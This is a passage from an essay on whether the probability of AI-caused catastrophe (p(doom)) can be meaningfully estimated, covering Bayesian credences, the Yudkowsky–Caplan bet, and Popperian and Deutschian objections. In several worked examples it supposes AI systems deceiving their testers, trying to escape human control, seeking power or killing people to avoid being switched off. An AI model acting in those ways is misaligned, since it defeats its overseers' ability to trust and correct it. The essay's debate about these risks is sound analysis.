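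Masrani denies this implication. He says the President thinks of several things he could do, looks for objections to each, asks his advisers for more, and picks the option that best survives them. The President immediately rules out alerting the plantations because it wouldn't accomplish anything. A commenter on *Re longtermism a response to the EA Forum part 2* grants that Masrani may be able to reject the credence assumption for beliefs, but thinks he will find it much harder to do so for bets. The commenter argues that a person's willingness to bet should still be a real number, because there is some limit to the odds the person will accept.

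A single choice, however, only sets a bound on the President's probability. Suppose that the alert costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the aliens attacked. If he wants to minimise expected losses, ordering the alert shows only that he puts the chance of an attack above 1%. Further choices could narrow the range, but only if he has a definite preference each time.

Many people don't have a single price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone might buy the ticket for 5p or less, sell it for 20p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. No bookmaker could make a sure profit from this person. People can have the same kind of gap when they compare likelihoods instead of naming prices. Konek explains that many Bayesians, including de Finetti and Savage, have given an important role to comparisons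 of the form "X is at least as likely as Y". A person may be sure that a catastrophe is more likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty, and less likely than drawing it from an urn of five, but have no opinion on whether it is more likely than drawing it from an urn of ten.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that de Finetti allowed people to have no credence in some propositions, and that some later Bayesians have defended inexact credences. So the appeal to choices shows that someone who acts on the risk will often be committed to limits on its probability, but not that everybody has an exact p(doom). A person whose range is 5% to 20% still disagrees with both LeCun and Yampolskiy.

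### Betting on the end of the world

If choices reveal credences, we can find out how likely people think extinction is by having them bet on it. An ordinary bet on extinction is worthless to the winner, so the sceptic pays the pessimist first, and the pessimist repays the money with interest if the world survives to an agreed date.

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made such a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. At first sight this suggests that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50% or more, since at any lower chance he would expect to repay, on average, more than the $100 he received.

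However, the calculation assumes that he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017. Most people would rather have money sooner, even if they expect to live. If r is the yearly rate at which Yudkowsky prefers money now to money later, leaving doom aside, then he breaks even when the probability of doom p satisfies

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³.

| Yearly preference for money now, after inflation | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
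|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone could therefore make the same bet whether they think doom is as likely as not or think it very unlikely but want cash. We can't infer Caplan's probability from the bet either. If he could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, he should have taken the bet at any p(doom) below 35%. He also had to allow for the chance that Yudkowsky would be unable or unwilling to pay.

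Ordinary loans complicate matters further, because a bank, like Caplan, can't collect if the world ends. Anyone who can borrow at less than 5.5% a year above inflation therefore gets a better deal from the bank than from Caplan, however likely doom is. Someone who accepts Caplan's terms anyway probably has reasons other than profiting from the end of the world. Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning his bets.

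Even someone certain of catastrophe might gain little from such a bet, because the early payment is useful only if they spend it before the catastrophe, and a person who already has enough money may not want to. If AI goes well and makes everybody rich, $200 in 2030 may matter little to either side. Raising the stakes would make people think harder, but it would also make default more likely. Bets can show that two people disagree and are willing to say so publicly, but they are a poor measure of the size of the disagreement.

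### A consistent number with nothing behind it

Even if we could measure somebody's credence exactly, it might be a bad guide to the world. Schwarz describes a person who accepts bets on something and says she is confident of it, but who also judges that the evidence gives it little support. We can make sense of her as having a high credence that she thinks the evidence doesn't justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that every p(doom) lacks adequate support. This is the original version of an essay they revised in 2026. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

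The forecaster might use past frequencies, as a car insurer does. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. People have proposed several for AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

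The forecaster might instead deduce the probability from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds. He has worked out that the burglar is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, so only the jewel's location is left to chance. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption very shaky, and even if it were true, it would not bear on loss of control.

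Asteroids are their example of an existential risk that people can estimate properly, although no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. As an invented example, suppose impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy. An impact a million times as powerful as one that happens every year would then happen about once in 260,000 years (8⁶). Scientists have also used physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The estimated frequency of impacts that large gives a probability of catastrophe.

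Narayanan and Kapoor don't count the forecaster's own judgement as a separate source of knowledge, because good judgement has to draw on past cases or on some understanding of how things work. They think calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. A good record on other questions might make up for the missing explanation, but they doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction.

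Masrani makes a similar complaint about Ord, whose estimate for AI starts from the experts' overall view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task this century. Masrani imagines another expert who has read the same literature and says 0.00001%, and a third who says the chance is over a thousand times greater than one half. The third expert's figure is impossible because no probability can exceed 1, but 0.00001% is consistent with the laws of probability.

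The difference between asteroid and AI forecasts is one of degree. Somebody has to judge how likely it is that the asteroid model is wrong, because the model can't supply that probability. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million for the coming century, but there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1%. That possibility adds one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the model's own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making this general point about improbable disasters, and they take it to mean that any forecaster who follows his advice will end up guessing. If so, careful asteroid forecasts contain a guess too. But observations have tested much of the asteroid model, so the guess covers only what is left over, whereas an AI forecast is almost entirely a guess.

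### Is a poorly grounded number worse than words?

Alexander had already answered the general complaint that people can't give probabilities to unique events. He argued in Astral Codex Ten that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. He gives the same 50% to heads on a fair coin, to heads on a coin with an unknown bias, and to one of two outcomes of a process he knows nothing about. Ordinary language works the same way. He would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and nobody has ever suggested the second idea. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

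Alexander thinks the alternative to a rough number is a vaguer word. "Very unlikely" describes both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is far less likely. He agrees that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

A probability and the evidence behind it are separate matters, but anyone planning to act on the probability needs to know both. Two people can each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one because she is sure the coin is fair and the other because he treats every possible bias as equally likely. After ten heads in a row, she still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, while he should say 11/12, or about 92%. Before the first toss, they would have given different advice about whether to wait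 for more tosses before betting.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on the principle. They allow that better-supported forecasts of AI catastrophe might become possible, though they don't expect this soon. They cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can deserve different responses. They judge that the present forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinion about them varies widely.

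In her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman argues that many serious risks lack a clear reference class and that this is no reason to stop forecasting them. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who thought forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today was about as hard as predicting the 2024 American election using only results from before the electoral system changed in 1804. He still thought it was worth trying. Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. In the same months, Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't invade, and Al Jazeera published an article saying that it would not.

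That is one success, chosen in hindsight, and the forecasters could watch troop movements and learned the outcome within three months. It shows that people can usefully forecast an event without an obvious reference class, but not that they can do so when the event is decades away and nobody agrees on the warning signs.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", and Hickman asks by how much. This objection is harder to answer than her other one, because their claim compares the probability of catastrophe under two policies and has no better reference class than anyone's p(doom). The policies they favour may not depend on the size of the increase, since they want measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

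## Why do Popperians refuse to put a number on it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the existing estimates of p(doom) are badly supported, but they could accept better ones. Popperians reject all such estimates because they hold that evidence never makes a theory probable. Popper argued for this long before people began estimating p(doom), and he allowed more uses of probability than some of his followers do.

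### Testing instead of confirming

Popper started by asking how science differs from pseudoscience. In *Science as Falsification*, an essay from his 1963 book *Conjectures and Refutations*, he points out that astrologers have a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" from horoscopes and biographies, so favourable evidence can't be what makes a theory scientific. Einstein's theory of gravity impressed him more because it implied that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the sun. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a different result would have counted heavily against the theory.

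In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper also argues that nobody can justify induction, the inference from particular observations to a universal statement. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white needs a principle that makes such inferences reliable. If she learned the principle from experience, she needed another principle to justify that inference, and so on without end. The principle can't be open to refutation either, because the first theory inferred with it that turned out to be false would refute it. She would have to treat it as an irrefutable truth about the world, known without experience, and Popper thought there were no such truths. Concluding only that it is "probable" that all swans are white doesn't help, because she would need a principle for that inference too.

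A Bayesian can accept much of this. A prior and evidence imply a posterior, and any assumption that the future will resemble the past must already be in the prior. The argument about induction then becomes an argument about which priors are reasonable, and Bayesians disagree about that.

Popper replaced the probability of a theory with its corroboration, an assessment of how well it has stood up to severe tests so far. A well-corroborated theory may still fail its next test. Popper at first went along with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's translation of the German word as "confirmation", because he thought words didn't matter, but he changed his mind when Carnap began to use "degree of confirmation" as another name for probability. Popper accepted that surviving tests makes people more confident in a theory, to varying degrees, but he considered this a question for psychology, not logic. By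 his standard, neither the theory that advanced AI will destroy humanity nor the theory that it will be safe has much corroboration.

### Bold claims are improbable claims

Popper also argued that scientists shouldn't want their theories to be probable. The prediction that AI will use an engineered pathogen to kill everyone in 2035 is more specific than the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2100, so there are more ways to refute it. It would be false if anybody was alive at the start of 2036, or if AI killed everyone in 2035 by some other means. Neither result would refute the broader prediction.

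The pathogen prediction must also be less probable, because the broad prediction is true whenever the pathogen prediction is. Suppose someone gives the broad prediction a probability of 10%. She thinks a pathogen would be the means in 30% of those cases, and that 5% of the pathogen cases would happen in 2035. Her probability for the pathogen prediction is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.15%.

Popper used the word "content" for how much a statement rules out. Scientists want theories with a lot of content, and adding content lowers probability, so he concluded that they can't be aiming at high probability. For example, the statement that AI either will or won't kill everyone has a probability of 100%, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

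Bayesians reply that content helps people decide which hypotheses to study, not how strongly to believe them. A biosecurity researcher has good reason to investigate the pathogen prediction even if she thinks it is almost certainly false, because it helps her choose which laboratories to inspect and which DNA orders to screen. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction from AI needs the probability of the broad prediction, which covers every route to extinction, including those nobody has described.

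Bold theories also gain the most credence when their predictions come true. Suppose one theory of AI gives a 90% chance that next year's systems will deceive their testers in a particular way, and a vaguer theory gives 10%. If the deception appears, the odds on the bold theory against the vague one rise ninefold, and if it doesn't, they fall to a ninth. Popper is right that science doesn't aim at high probability alone, but few Bayesians think it does. His argument also depends on comparing the probabilities of the two predictions, so it can hardly show that those predictions have no probabilities.

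### Theories and events

P(doom) is the probability of an event. Popper accepted that events can have probabilities but denied that theories can. He was arguing against Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who wanted to define the probability of a theory as a frequency.

Popper considered two ways to define a theory's probability as a frequency. One is to count how many of its testable claims come out true, but then a theory that failed half its tests would still have a probability of one half. The other is to place the theory in a series of similar theories and ask what share of them has survived. If three quarters have survived, every theory in the series gets a probability of 75%, including those already refuted. A sceptic who dismisses AI doom because all earlier prophecies of the end of the world failed is reasoning in a similar way, and has to explain why AI doom belongs in that series.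 Popper's objections don't affect a Bayesian who treats a theory's probability as a credence, since a credence doesn't have to equal any frequency.

But an estimate of p(doom) usually depends on theories. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the theory that training tends to produce power-seeking AI systems, and thinks doom is 60% likely if the theory is true and 2% likely if it is false. Their p(doom) is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 19.4%. A Popperian would object to the 30%. They would say that training either has this tendency or it doesn't, and that a researcher who wants to know should design an experiment that could refute the theory. A Bayesian would welcome the experiment but may have to make a decision before anyone has run it.

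### Long runs and single events

Popper's demand for falsifiability seems to exclude probabilities even for coins. A fair coin has about a 1 in 10³⁷ chance of landing heads at least 700 times in a thousand tosses, which is still not zero. No finite series of tosses can strictly contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Popper admitted that this seemed fatal to his ideas, because physicists routinely use probabilities and know when to reject them.

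Popper solved the problem with a rule that scientists should never attribute an effect they can reproduce at will to a long run of accidents. Without a rule like this, anyone could explain anything as an accident. He imagined a world where particles move entirely at random. If that world lasted long enough, the particles would almost certainly happen to move as the law of gravity requires for some period, and our own experience might fall within that period.

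The rule allows for very improbable events. All the molecules in a small volume of gas might rush into one corner for a moment, but a physicist who saw this couldn't reproduce it, and so could never find out whether the observation was a mistake. But if somebody tosses a coin a thousand times, gets 700 heads, and gets about 700 again whenever she repeats the experiment, the rule requires her to reject the claim that the coin is fair.

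Extinction can't be repeated in this way. If Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is right, neither extinction nor survival would be improbable enough to count against it. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is more open to refutation, because survival would then be a 1 in 10,000 event, but nobody could rerun the century to see whether humanity survived again. A prediction that AI will certainly kill everyone by 2036 does better by Popper's standard than Hubinger's estimate, because anyone alive in 2037 will know it was false.

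Popper accepted some probabilities for single events. He discussed the probability that a particular man will die within a given period, which depends on whether we class him by age or by occupation. There is no general rule for choosing the class, although Popper thought the narrowest was often best if it was large enough to provide good statistics. He didn't mind calling the result a degree of rational belief, or an admission of how little we know about the man, as long as it was based on a tested frequency. An insurer can base a 50-year-old roofer's probability of death on such a frequency, but nobody can do that for p(doom).

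### Propensities

When Popper moved to the propensity theory, he stopped requiring that a probability be a frequency and accepted that the outcome of a single event could be truly undetermined. A single radium atom, for example, has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. But the theory ties probabilities to experimental set-ups, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

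The theory works well for radium because physicists can specify the conditions that produce the chance and recreate them with other atoms. The conditions that might produce an AI catastrophe include the plans of several companies, the laws of many countries and the workings of machines that nobody has built. There may be an objective chance of catastrophe under these conditions, but nobody can list them all, and they change whenever somebody makes an important decision.

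The propensity theory therefore gives Popperians a reason to call p(doom) untestable, but not meaningless. A person who says 20% could be making a conjecture about a real propensity. In 1934 Popper dismissed some untestable ideas about chance as metaphysical. In later notes to the book, he wrote that people can argue rationally about such ideas and criticise them, even though no observation could refute them. People could argue about a p(doom) in the same way if the person who offers it gives reasons.

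### The proof of 1983

Popper and the philosopher David Miller (1983) published *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* in the journal Nature. They noted that Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years, and they considered this one "pretty".

Write h for a hypothesis and e for some evidence. Logically, h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e". The evidence guarantees that "h or e" is true, so any support for this part is a matter of deduction. The other part, "h or not e", means the same as "if e, then h" in the logician's sense, where an "if" statement is false only when e is true and h is false. Popper and Miller regarded this as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The change in the probability of h is always the sum of the changes in the two parts, and the change in the part that goes beyond the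 evidence is

−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)).

This is negative unless e was certain beforehand or makes h certain. So the evidence counts against the part of the hypothesis that it doesn't guarantee.

For example, the woman who was waiting to see whether AI systems would try to escape human control began with a 10% credence in doom and a 24% credence that they would try. Seeing them try raised her credence in doom to 25%.

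| Statement | Before the attempts | After the attempts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Doom or attempts | 28% | 100% | +72 |
| If attempts, then doom | 82% | 25% | −57 |

Popper and Miller called their argument "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability". According to *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the statistician I. J. Good criticised it, Isaac Levi tried to improve it, and Michael Redhead criticised it in a new way.

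The algebra is correct. The dispute is mostly about the premise that "if e, then h" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* identifies this premise as the idea behind the proof. Most people would say that the doom itself is the part that goes beyond the evidence in this example, since the attempts have happened and the doom hasn't. The "if" statement started at 82% mainly because there was a 76% chance of no attempts, which would have made it true whether or not doom was coming. The attempts ruled out that possibility. Dunn and Hellman divided the hypothesis differently, into "h and e" and "h and not e", and reached the opposite conclusion about induction. Another critic of the proof, who preferred Redhead's objection, answered that these aren't parts of the hypothesis, since each is a stronger claim than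 the hypothesis itself.

Even someone who accepts the premise has no reason to go back to 10%. Popper and Miller agree that the probability of doom has risen to 25%, and deny only that the rise counts as inductive support. A person deciding how worried to be needs the 25%, whatever the rise is called.

### Bayesian statistics without probable theories

People can use Bayesian statistics without believing that evidence makes theories probable. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the best Bayesian work resembles Popper's method of conjecture and refutation. A statistician builds a model, fits it to data using Bayes' theorem, and generates artificial data from the fitted model. If the real data differ from the artificial data in a way that matters, she rejects the model and builds a better one.

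Andrew Gelman and his colleagues did this when they studied how income affects voting in the United States. They first assumed that some states were more Republican than others but that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey answers showed that it didn't. When they let the effect vary, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they tried to include ethnic groups, but the improved model failed too, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

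Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior as an assumption to test along with the rest of the model, not necessarily as anyone's degree of belief. Most statisticians think that all their models are false, so their honest credence in the whole set would be zero. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that Bayes' theorem can't lead anyone to a possibility that the prior left out. Adding "none of the above" doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how probable the evidence would be if some unimagined theory were true. The estimate of 19.4% has a similar weakness. It includes a 2% probability of doom if its theory of power-seeking is false, but "false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

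Gelman and Shalizi share Popper's view of induction but find his work on probability of little use. They say his idea of a test, in which a theory fails if an observation it implies doesn't occur, is inadequate for statistical models. They complain that he ignored the methods statisticians had developed for testing them, and report that few people think his account of corroboration succeeded.

Their approach doesn't justify p(doom) estimates. A statistician can check a fitted model of an election by comparing the thousands of survey answers it implies with real ones, but a bare "20%" implies no such data. Someone who derived the 20% from a detailed model of AI progress could test parts of that model, but would still have to judge how much to trust the untested parts.

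### Explanations that are hard to vary

Many of Popper's current followers came to him through David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that science seeks good explanations, which are hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. Someone could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can change that detail without spoiling the explanation. The tilt also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

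Deutsch thinks that credences play no part in science. In a 2014 blog post he supposed, for the sake of argument, that a number could measure whatever science tries to maximise. The theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun would score highly, and if the number were a probability, its denial would get whatever was left over from 100%. But "fusion does not power the sun" explains nothing, so Deutsch thinks it should score zero. He also pointed out that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero. Yet physicists understand far more with both theories than they would with neither.

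This is a good argument against treating probability as a measure of how good an explanation is. But someone who asks for a p(doom) wants to know whether an event will happen, and "AI won't kill everyone" is a good answer even though it explains nothing.

Deutsch's test can even mislead us about events. Suppose someone argues that an AI system would kill people to obtain their resources, and when challenged says that it might do so to avoid being switched off. A follower of Deutsch would be suspicious, because the explanation has changed while the conclusion has stayed the same. Sometimes the person is indeed protecting a conclusion he won't give up. But there may be several routes to the same disaster, and each extra route makes it more probable. Similarly, a beginner will almost certainly lose to a chess grandmaster, even though nobody can say which moves will beat him.

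### The debate of November 2024

Masrani and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics and machine learning, host the podcast Increments. In November 2024 they defended Popper's approach against Shapira on Doom Debates, and they said afterwards that they got only about halfway through the first subject. The references they published with the episode include a disproof of probabilistic induction that is also meant to cover Solomonoff induction.

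When Shapira asked Chugg and Masrani for their p(doom), Chugg said his number would vary wildly from day to day and would rest on a hunch he wasn't willing to defend or bet on. He preferred to discuss the actual disagreements about AI. Masrani said he objected on principle to putting numbers on his beliefs but was happy to describe them. He worried about autonomous weapons and facial recognition, and put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

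Shapira then asked whether humanity had more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction or collapse in the next century, from any cause. Masrani answered, "Numbers are meaningless", but offered to compare the danger with other things. Shapira asked whether the future felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, and Masrani said it was solid. He agreed that he wouldn't have said so at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

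Masrani and Chugg accept some probability estimates. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Chugg accepts figures for asteroid impacts because they are based on counts and physical models, but he said that nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. For the same reason, he and Masrani object to the way people use Ord's estimates. *The Precipice* lists 1 in 10 for AI beside 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, so a reader could conclude that AI is a thousand times as dangerous as supervolcanoes. Masrani and Chugg argue that dividing one figure by the other makes no sense, because the volcano and asteroid figures are based on measured rates and the AI figure on opinion.

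A Bayesian would say that all three are Ord's credences, and that the asteroid figure has better evidence behind it. On this view, the ratio describes Ord's opinion correctly but doesn't show how easily that opinion might change. The complaint is a fair warning to readers of the list. But if it concerns only the quality of the evidence, one can make it without rejecting credences, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

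Chugg's best example was an engineer designing a satellite, who relies on general relativity although physicists know that the theory fails at very small scales. She doesn't average several theories, weighted by their probabilities. Masrani added that evidence for quantum mechanics doesn't reduce what we know from relativity, though it would have to if the two theories were competing for a fixed amount of probability. Shapira answered that he needed a high probability only for the prediction that the satellite would work. He gave less than 1% to the idea that some unknown force would knock it off course. His answer seems right, because a theory can be false in general and still be almost certain to give the correct orbit. But it also means that Shapira assigns probabilities to predictions more than to theories, which is close to the distinction Popper drew.

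### Ranking dangers without numbers

Masrani and Chugg still want to say that some dangers are more serious than others. Chugg told Shapira that he worried about the United States getting involved in conflicts that "increase the likelihood of nuclear war". A good explanation is enough to support this kind of comparison without a number. Getting involved adds ways for a nuclear war to start, and if it removes none, nuclear war becomes more likely whatever its probability was before.

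Comparing AI with nuclear war is harder, because neither danger includes the other. A Popperian might rank them by how well the argument for each has survived criticism, but such a ranking can be a bad guide to action. A detailed account of how AI could kill everyone with a pathogen may survive criticism better than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone somehow. If one safety measure would prevent only the pathogen catastrophe, and another would prevent every AI catastrophe at the same cost and with no other effects, it would be a mistake to choose the first because the argument for the pathogen catastrophe was better. A ranking of dangers therefore has to follow at least one law of probability, that a broader danger is never less likely than a narrower one it includes. Popper's own argument about content relies on the same law.

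De Finetti proposed further conditions in 1931. For example, if someone thinks nuclear war is more likely than an engineered pandemic, she should also think that "nuclear war or an asteroid" is more likely than "a pandemic or an asteroid", provided that no two of these can happen together. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a ranking that meets all of de Finetti's conditions but that no set of probabilities fits. This gives Popperians some support, because it shows that a person can rank dangers sensibly without having underlying probabilities that questioning could reveal.

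A Popperian who compares these dangers with chances that everyone agrees about commits herself to numerical bounds on them. Chugg accepts statistics for asteroids. Suppose those statistics give a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic impact this century, and Masrani considers the Rapture less likely than an impact. If AI doom is no more likely than the Rapture, as his remark suggests, he is committed to a p(doom) below one in a million.

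He could avoid this by refusing to rank AI against asteroids at all, which would fit his complaint about comparing things that people shouldn't compare. But then he couldn't say that AI doom is the less likely of the two, as he seems to do when he calls it science fiction. His ranking would also have gaps. A ranking with gaps is coherent, but many Bayesians allow them too.

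## Does the unpredictability of new knowledge rule out such forecasts?

Popperians have another objection to p(doom), which applies to events as well as theories. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. If he was right, no evidence available today could justify saying that AI will probably destroy humanity.

### Popper's argument

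Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that allow people to foretell it. His main target was Marxism, which taught that the crises of capitalism would get worse until socialism replaced it. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
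2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. Therefore, historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* identifies the second step as key. Popper found that step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would have invented it then.

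Popper allowed some predictions about society. Economists, for example, could predict what will happen under stated conditions and test their theories that way. By the same standard, a researcher may predict that AI systems trained in a certain way will deceive their testers, but not that AI will end humanity by 2100, since that depends on what people learn before then.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the second step is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. A professor could equally tell his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. The article accepts that there will be many surprising discoveries, and objects only to Popper's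 claim to have proved it by logic. It adds that people who can't foresee everything important may still foresee something important, such as the end of capitalism.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, accepts that Popper refuted Marx's kind of theory but not the kind held by Oswald Spengler, who thought that civilisations grow and decline like living things. Popper's argument doesn't apply to a forecast if new knowledge would make no difference to the predicted outcome. Forecasts about AI don't qualify for this exception, because almost everyone agrees that the outcome depends on what researchers discover.

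### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch turned Popper's argument into a general rule. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. Zender quotes him in *The Unknowable Future* as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will affect the result. A 20% estimate of doom therefore breaks the rule as much as a claim that doom is certain.

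Deutsch explained the rule to the podcaster Joe Walker with an example about energy. In 1900, physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could produce power, so a forecaster could not have included nuclear power stations in a prediction about the next century. Even a forecaster who had somehow learned about them might have concluded that people would stop burning fossil fuels and that the climate would be safe. He would have been wrong, because he couldn't have foreseen the movement against nuclear power.

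An existential catastrophe from AI depends on new ideas in at least two ways. Nobody yet knows how to build a machine that could overpower humanity, or what methods people will have for controlling one by the time it exists. When Walker asked in *Against Bayesianism* whether people should use estimates like Ord's 1 in 6 to decide which dangers to work on, Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not." He made an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, whose orbits astronomers can calculate, but not for objects from the distant Oort cloud, because he thinks nobody can estimate how likely those are to hit us.

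Deutsch doesn't always follow the rule himself. He told Walker that human knowledge is already changing the atmosphere and will change it more in future, which is a forecast about something that new knowledge will affect. He also said that astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, even though people might one day learn to move the planet, because moving it would take extreme changes in the human condition. He seems to think such knowledge is a long way off, which is at least a rough opinion about how likely it is to arrive soon.

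Walker also reminded Deutsch of a passage in Deutsch's book about people becoming immortal within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that the passage was a mistake if he had written it as a prophecy, but acceptable if it only described his personal conjecture. Many people who give a p(doom) would say they, too, are only describing a personal conjecture.

### What people can know about a discovery before anyone makes it

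A forecaster can have some idea whether a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. A company starting human trials of a drug can't know the results in advance, but it can sensibly put the chance of approval at about 10%.

A Bayesian can include future remedies in a p(doom) in the same way, without knowing what they would be. Suppose she thinks doom is 2% likely if researchers find a reliable way to control powerful AI in time, and 40% likely if they don't. If she gives them a 50% chance of finding one, her p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 21%.

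But her answer depends heavily on that 50%. If she gave the researchers a 90% chance, her p(doom) would be about 6%, and at 20% it would be about 32%. She has nothing like the thousands of earlier trials that the drug company can count. So Popper's argument shows which part of her estimate has the least support, but not that the estimate is impossible.

Some forecasts of discovery have done well for decades. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years gives about 77 billion, and Apple's largest chip of 2021 had 57 billion, though Moore couldn't have described most of the inventions that made this possible.

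World population also depends on new medicines and farming methods. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reviewed old forecasts, including one from 1980 that the population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion.

Other forecasts failed badly. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that scientists had discovered the most important laws of physics and were very unlikely ever to replace them. Within about ten years, physicists had the beginnings of quantum theory and relativity. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the opposite mistake in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

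Moore had measurements of a steady trend sustained by thousands of small improvements. The chip industry also adopted his forecast as a target, which helped make it come true. Michelson and Simon had no such trend to extend. Progress in AI looks somewhat like Moore's case, because researchers can measure computing power and test scores, although forecasts of test scores made in 2022 were mostly too low. Finding a reliable way to control powerful AI looks more like Simon's case, since nobody can say how much of the work is done. Even someone who had perfectly forecast the number of transistors in 2021 would have known little about what people would use them for.

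### Political forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and others for long-range political forecasts. By 2022, all the forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead could be checked. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared the forecasts with what happened.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. For forty cases, the 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers compared people who worked on each subject with well-educated people who didn't.

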